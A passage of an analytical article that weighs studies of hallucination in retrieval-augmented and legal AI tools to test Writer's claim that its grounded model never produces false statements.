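A system can also become more useful by answering questions that it would otherwise decline. Wedge, Stutter and colleagues measured this in *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), using an agent built on GPT-5.4 that could search several times before answering. They used 510 questions from MoNaCo, a collection of difficult, human-written questions about Wikipedia, such as which battles the Dutch and the English fought in the first three Anglo-Dutch Wars and who won each one. They told the agent to answer "unknown" if it could not find the necessary information.

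Their graph was much simpler than the one Writer describes. It recorded which sections and paragraphs belong to each article and which articles link to one another, but not facts such as who won a battle. One version of the agent could only run vector searches over chunks. Another could also search article titles, read section headings, open particular sections and follow links. A third had no documents and answered from what the model had learned in training. The table shows the median of three runs, so some columns do not add up to 510.

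| Result | Vector search only | With graph tools | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 58 | 142 | 174 |
| Wrong or incomplete | 84 | 191 | 301 |
| Abstained | 363 | 177 | 35 |

The graph tools more than doubled both the number of fully correct answers and the number of wrong or incomplete ones, mainly because the agent abstained half as often. Of the questions it tried to answer, the agent got 41% fully right with vector search alone and 43% with the graph tools.

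Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If each fully correct answer earns a point and each wrong or incomplete one loses a point, vector search alone does slightly better, scoring −31 to the graph tools' −49. If partly correct answers get partial credit, the graph tools score higher, 63 to 35. A marketing team looking for background material might welcome the extra answers, but a hospital might prefer the system that declines to answer more often.

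The reduction in hallucinations in the paper's title is relative to the model without documents. The share of all questions that received an answer with at least one false claim was 10% with vector search and 26% with the graph. Wedge and colleagues count any false claim as a hallucination, even one caused by a missing document rather than invented by the model.

The agent also made little use of the links. It never used the tool for finding the shortest path between two articles, and it rarely looked up an article's neighbours. It mostly searched for titles, read section headings and opened selected sections. The title search is a form of vector search. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from making the documents easier to navigate, which a company could do without extracting a graph of facts. Wedge and colleagues suggest that models tend to use the search tools that appeared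 in their training, so a model trained more on following links might benefit more from them.

Neo4j, which sells a graph database, funded the study, though the finding that an agent ignores the links does little to promote such a product. Wedge and colleagues did not study richer graphs, such as the kind Writer builds with a language model, so their results may understate what Writer's product can do.

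None of these three studies tested Writer's product, and the graph methods they tested varied so widely that the results cannot show where Knowledge Graph would rank. A high place for Writer's Palmyra models on a general ranking such as Stanford's HELM would not show this either, because HELM compares language models, not retrieval systems.

The benefit to a customer would also depend on what its staff ask. Writer's documentation gives "What is our refund policy?" as an example question for Knowledge Graph. One page of a policy document probably answers that, and good vector search should find it. The nurse's question about a painkiller is much closer to the kind of question on which graphs have beaten vector search. A company could sort a few hundred of its own questions into these two groups before paying for a graph.

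## Whether grounded answers can still be invented

A more accurate system does not necessarily hallucinate less. Suppose two systems each answer 86 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 14, one responds that it cannot find the answer, while the other misleads users by inventing one. Writer's RobustQA score of 86.31 does not distinguish between these cases, so it cannot show that Knowledge Graph reduces hallucination.

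A hallucination rate has the opposite weakness, because a system that never answers gets a perfect score. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) found that scoring only the statements a model makes rewards abstention, and that models ranked differently when the score also covered the facts they left out. A customer therefore needs both figures, measured on the same questions.

### Four ways a grounded answer can fail

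When a system does answer, it can go wrong in several ways. Suppose the nurse from Habib's example asks about a painkiller:

1. The search misses the passage that matters, and the model answers anyway. The note about the patient's kidneys never reaches the model, which approves the drug.
2. The search finds an outdated or inapplicable version, such as a dosing policy that the hospital has since replaced.
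3. The model gets the right passage but misreads it or adds to it. The note warns against large doses, and the model reports that small doses are safe.
4. The citation does not support the sentence. The advice may be correct, but the linked page is about a different drug.

A graph is most useful for finding passages that retrieval would otherwise miss. It could also help with outdated passages if it records that one policy replaced another. It has little influence over how the model interprets a passage or which citation it attaches.

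Retrieval can also make an answer worse. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with and without retrieved text. For every model, retrieval did no harm in more than 75% of cases. That is mostly reassuring, but the extra text could still have misled the model on a fair number of questions.

### Writer's test of its own finance model

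Writer has measured part of the problem. In *Expect the Unexpected*, Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models, including Writer's Palmyra-Fin, on 220 questions about American companies' annual reports. They put each report directly into the model's input, so the test, FailSafeQA, measures how a model handles a document, not how well Knowledge Graph finds one.

The researchers, all from Writer, then misspelled the question, cut it down to keywords, reworded it as a layperson might, or added scanning errors to the report. A good model should still answer these versions. In two other versions, they attached an unrelated report or none, and a good model should decline to answer. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded each response from 1 to 6, and 4 or above counted as a pass. The table gives the percentage of responses that passed for six of the models.

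| Model | Original question | Every answerable version | Unrelated report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer Palmyra-Fin | 96 | 83 | 95 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95 | 85 | 89 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95 | 83 | 81 | 66 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 98 | 90 | 67 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 85 | 52 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 80 | 51 | 22 |

The models have similar scores in the first column but differ more on the cases in which they should have declined to answer. The most accurate model, o3-mini, failed 41% of those cases. Palmyra-Fin had the best average on them, 80%, but Qwen2.5-32B was only one point behind, or about four responses out of 440.

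Palmyra-Fin failed one time in five when it had no relevant information. It passed 65% of the cases that asked it to write something, such as a blog post, compared with 83% of plain questions. This weakness matters to the many Writer customers who use it for marketing copy.

The results call for caution because Writer designed the test and its own model came first. The choice of Qwen2.5-72B as judge looks less worrying, since it scored itself well below Palmyra-Fin. Kamble and colleagues point out that ordinary software can catch a failed upload before the question reaches the model. An unrelated report is harder to catch, and Palmyra-Fin handled that case best.

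### Legal tools sold as free of hallucination

Legal research companies have made promises much like Habib's. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext wrote that its assistant "does not make up facts". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) checked such promises with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions in advance so they could not pick ones to suit a result. A peer-reviewed journal published the study in 2025, but it tested the products as they were in spring 2024.

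The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if its cited source did not support it. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, which Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters also sells, hallucinated on about 17% of questions, but it refused to answer or gave an uncited answer on 62%. More than 40% of its remaining answers contained a hallucination.

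All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without documents. But when the two Thomson Reuters products did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Magesh and colleagues also compared each hallucinated answer with the documents behind it to find likely causes. An answer can have more than one cause, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
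|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Outdated or inapplicable source | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Better retrieval, which is what Habib offers, might have prevented many of Lexis's errors but fewer of Westlaw's. Westlaw's search often found relevant cases that the model then misread. In one answer, it attributed to the Supreme Court the opposite of the court's actual decision. Lexis presented a rule about searching cars as current law while citing the decision that had overturned it. Such a mistake is harder to notice than an invented case because the link works and the case is real.

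LexisNexis told Legal Dive that its own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination". It also explained that "linked" means a user can open and review the reference. That is useful, but many lawyers would take "hallucination-free" to promise much more.

Newer legal tools may be better. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 questions to ChatGPT and three specialist products in July, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. The four products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy. On an overall score that also covered sources and clarity, they got 74% to 78%, while lawyers working without generative AI got 69%. The study used different questions and scoring from Stanford's, so the difference between their results does not measure progress. Neither LexisNexis nor Westlaw appeared in the results, and vendors were allowed to withdraw before publication.

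*"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (LLRX, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found mistakes in a brief whose author had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. One brief cannot establish an error rate, and the article warns against applying the Stanford results to current products.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) report a more recent rate in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, for research systems rather than commercial products. They paired two search methods with four models and asked about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. On data protection, GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest share of unsupported claims, at 1.5%, yet 20% of its answers contained at least one. Even when the rate per claim is low, a long answer can easily contain an unsupported claim. GPT-5's answers averaged about 18 claims, and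 if each has a 1.5% chance of lacking support, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.985^18, or about 24%.

When vector search replaced keyword search, the share of GPT-5's answers with an unsupported claim rose from 20% to 36%. This supports Habib's view that the choice of retrieval affects hallucination, although keyword search, the better method here, is old and simple. The civil code results look less reliable because, for several systems, more answers contradicted the evidence than contained any unsupported claim. That should be impossible, since a contradicted claim is also unsupported.

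### When the model has the right text

Habib's argument holds only if a model keeps to the evidence it is given. Some recent results come close to showing that models do. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a retrieval system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. When researchers supplied the correct passages for 2,989 answers, a large Qwen model hallucinated in about 1% to 4% of them, depending on its instructions. Gemma 4, which is small enough to run on a portable device, did about as well. Gemma 3n hallucinated roughly twice as often as Gemma 4. Asking for more clinical detail raised the rate slightly, because the extra detail sometimes went beyond the supplied passages.

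The amount of text also affects how often models invent answers. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database of made-up facts and included questions about people and things that appear nowhere in them, so any specific answer to those questions is invented. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best of 35 open-weight models invented answers 1.19% of the time, and other strong models did so 5% to 7% of the time. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that Roig tested did so more than 10% of the time.

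This is a good argument for retrieval in general, because a model given a few relevant snippets should invent less than one given a whole archive. It also complicates Bergum's advice to skip retrieval for small collections, since 300 long documents could easily exceed 200,000 tokens.

Roig, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, also found that a model can be good at finding facts and still often invent them. GLM 4.5 got about 97% of all questions right and invented answers to under 2% of the trick questions. One large Qwen3 model got 89% of all questions right but invented answers to more than 20% of the trick ones.

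A model's outdated knowledge can influence its answer even after it has retrieved text. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after their training. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ran a search, opened none of the 18 results, and confirmed that Alex Chriss was still PayPal's chief executive, five months after he was replaced. Luna opened no page in 54% of its searches.

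Both models made fewer errors when the page was in their input than when they had to find it among search results. On 50 claims about sport, Gemma 4 31B went from accepting 14 outdated claims to accepting none. The smaller Qwen3 8B went from 16 errors in 49 claims to 8. In Qwen3 8B, the new answer often ranked above the old one at first, but fell below it in the final layers. For a company whose prices or policies change, the choice of model therefore matters even when the search finds the right page.

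Results from practising lawyers are less encouraging. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM, which had access to a small set of relevant briefs. They found problems in 66% of the outputs. The problems included missed legal nuances as well as invented citations, so the figure is not a hallucination rate.

### Citations that do not support the answer

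A citation lets a reader check an answer, but it does not prove that the answer came from the cited source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises two relevant studies. Wu and colleagues found that about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the cited sources. Van Dort and Heuss examined the internal workings of a retrieval-based model and found that whether it cited a passage was separable from whether the statement came from that passage.

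Sometimes the only problem is a badly chosen quotation. In a test on clinical questions, *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) found that the quotes Claude Opus 5 attached fully established 37% of its claims. When a second model searched the rest of what Claude had read, the share with support rose to 85%. The claims were mostly sound, but a nurse who checked only the quotes often could not have confirmed them.

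More citations do not make an answer more reliable. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked the sources that AI research agents gave and found that the agents that cited more were less accurate. OpenAI's models cited the most and scored 39% to 59% on factual support, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77%.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame much of the problem on how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

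Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess is worth

*p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it should abstain.

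Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, accept that retrieval reduces hallucination, but argue that the usual grading still rewards a guess when retrieval finds no clear answer. Writer's FailSafeQA goes some way towards fixing this, because a model can pass part of it only by declining to answer. Their argument explains why guessing persists, but it does not prove that every system must guess, since a model that always declined would never hallucinate, though it would be useless.

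Leading models still guess often when they have no documents. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of abstaining on questions it fails to answer correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put this rate at 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. Accuracy rose only modestly, so the newer model improved mostly by abstaining more often.

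A rate of 51% means that a model answered falsely on 51% of the questions it did not get right, not on 51% of all questions. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and has a 51% rate gives about five false answers, while one that gets 30 right and has a 10% rate gives seven. The rates do not measure grounded answers, but they suggest how differently two models might behave when a company's search finds nothing.

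### The "never" claim

Habib's 2023 claim that Writer's model would never produce anything factually incorrect is not credible given this evidence. None of these studies tested that model, but even the best of the much newer models go beyond the correct text they are given in about 1% of answers. Two years after the claim, Writer's own finance model failed a fifth of the cases in which it should have declined to answer. For the same reasons, the claim is not credible even if read charitably to mean that the model would state nothing its documents do not support. Writer's own flag for unsourced text also suggests that the model can produce such text.

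Even a trial with no errors could not have proved "never." A system that gets 1% of its answers wrong still has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake.

Small error rates also compound when a task has several steps. Habib's nurse needs information from five kinds of source, from the patient's history to the drug makers' advice. If we treat Writer's RobustQA score of 86.31% as the chance that each lookup succeeds, and assume the lookups are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8631^5, or about 48%. To raise that to 95%, each lookup would have to succeed about 99% of the time. Real lookups are not fully independent, and some failures would be abstentions, but a system that scores well on single questions can still fail often on tasks that need several answers.

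Habib's best reply is that companies can accept some errors if they are rarer than before and easy to trace, and grounding can provide both. The legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, supplying the right page removed nearly all of some models' outdated answers, and the products outscored lawyers in the Vals AI test. People also make mistakes, and they don't always link to the page they relied on. A 2% error rate may be acceptable for an employee who reads each draft and opens its sources before using it.

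The reply is much weaker where nobody checks the answers. Magesh and colleagues note that verifying every claim and citation uses up some of the time the tool was supposed to save. The insurer in Habib's example wants to process 700 patient files an hour. If the system made a serious mistake in 1% of them, it would get seven files wrong every hour, and a reviewer would not know which ones.
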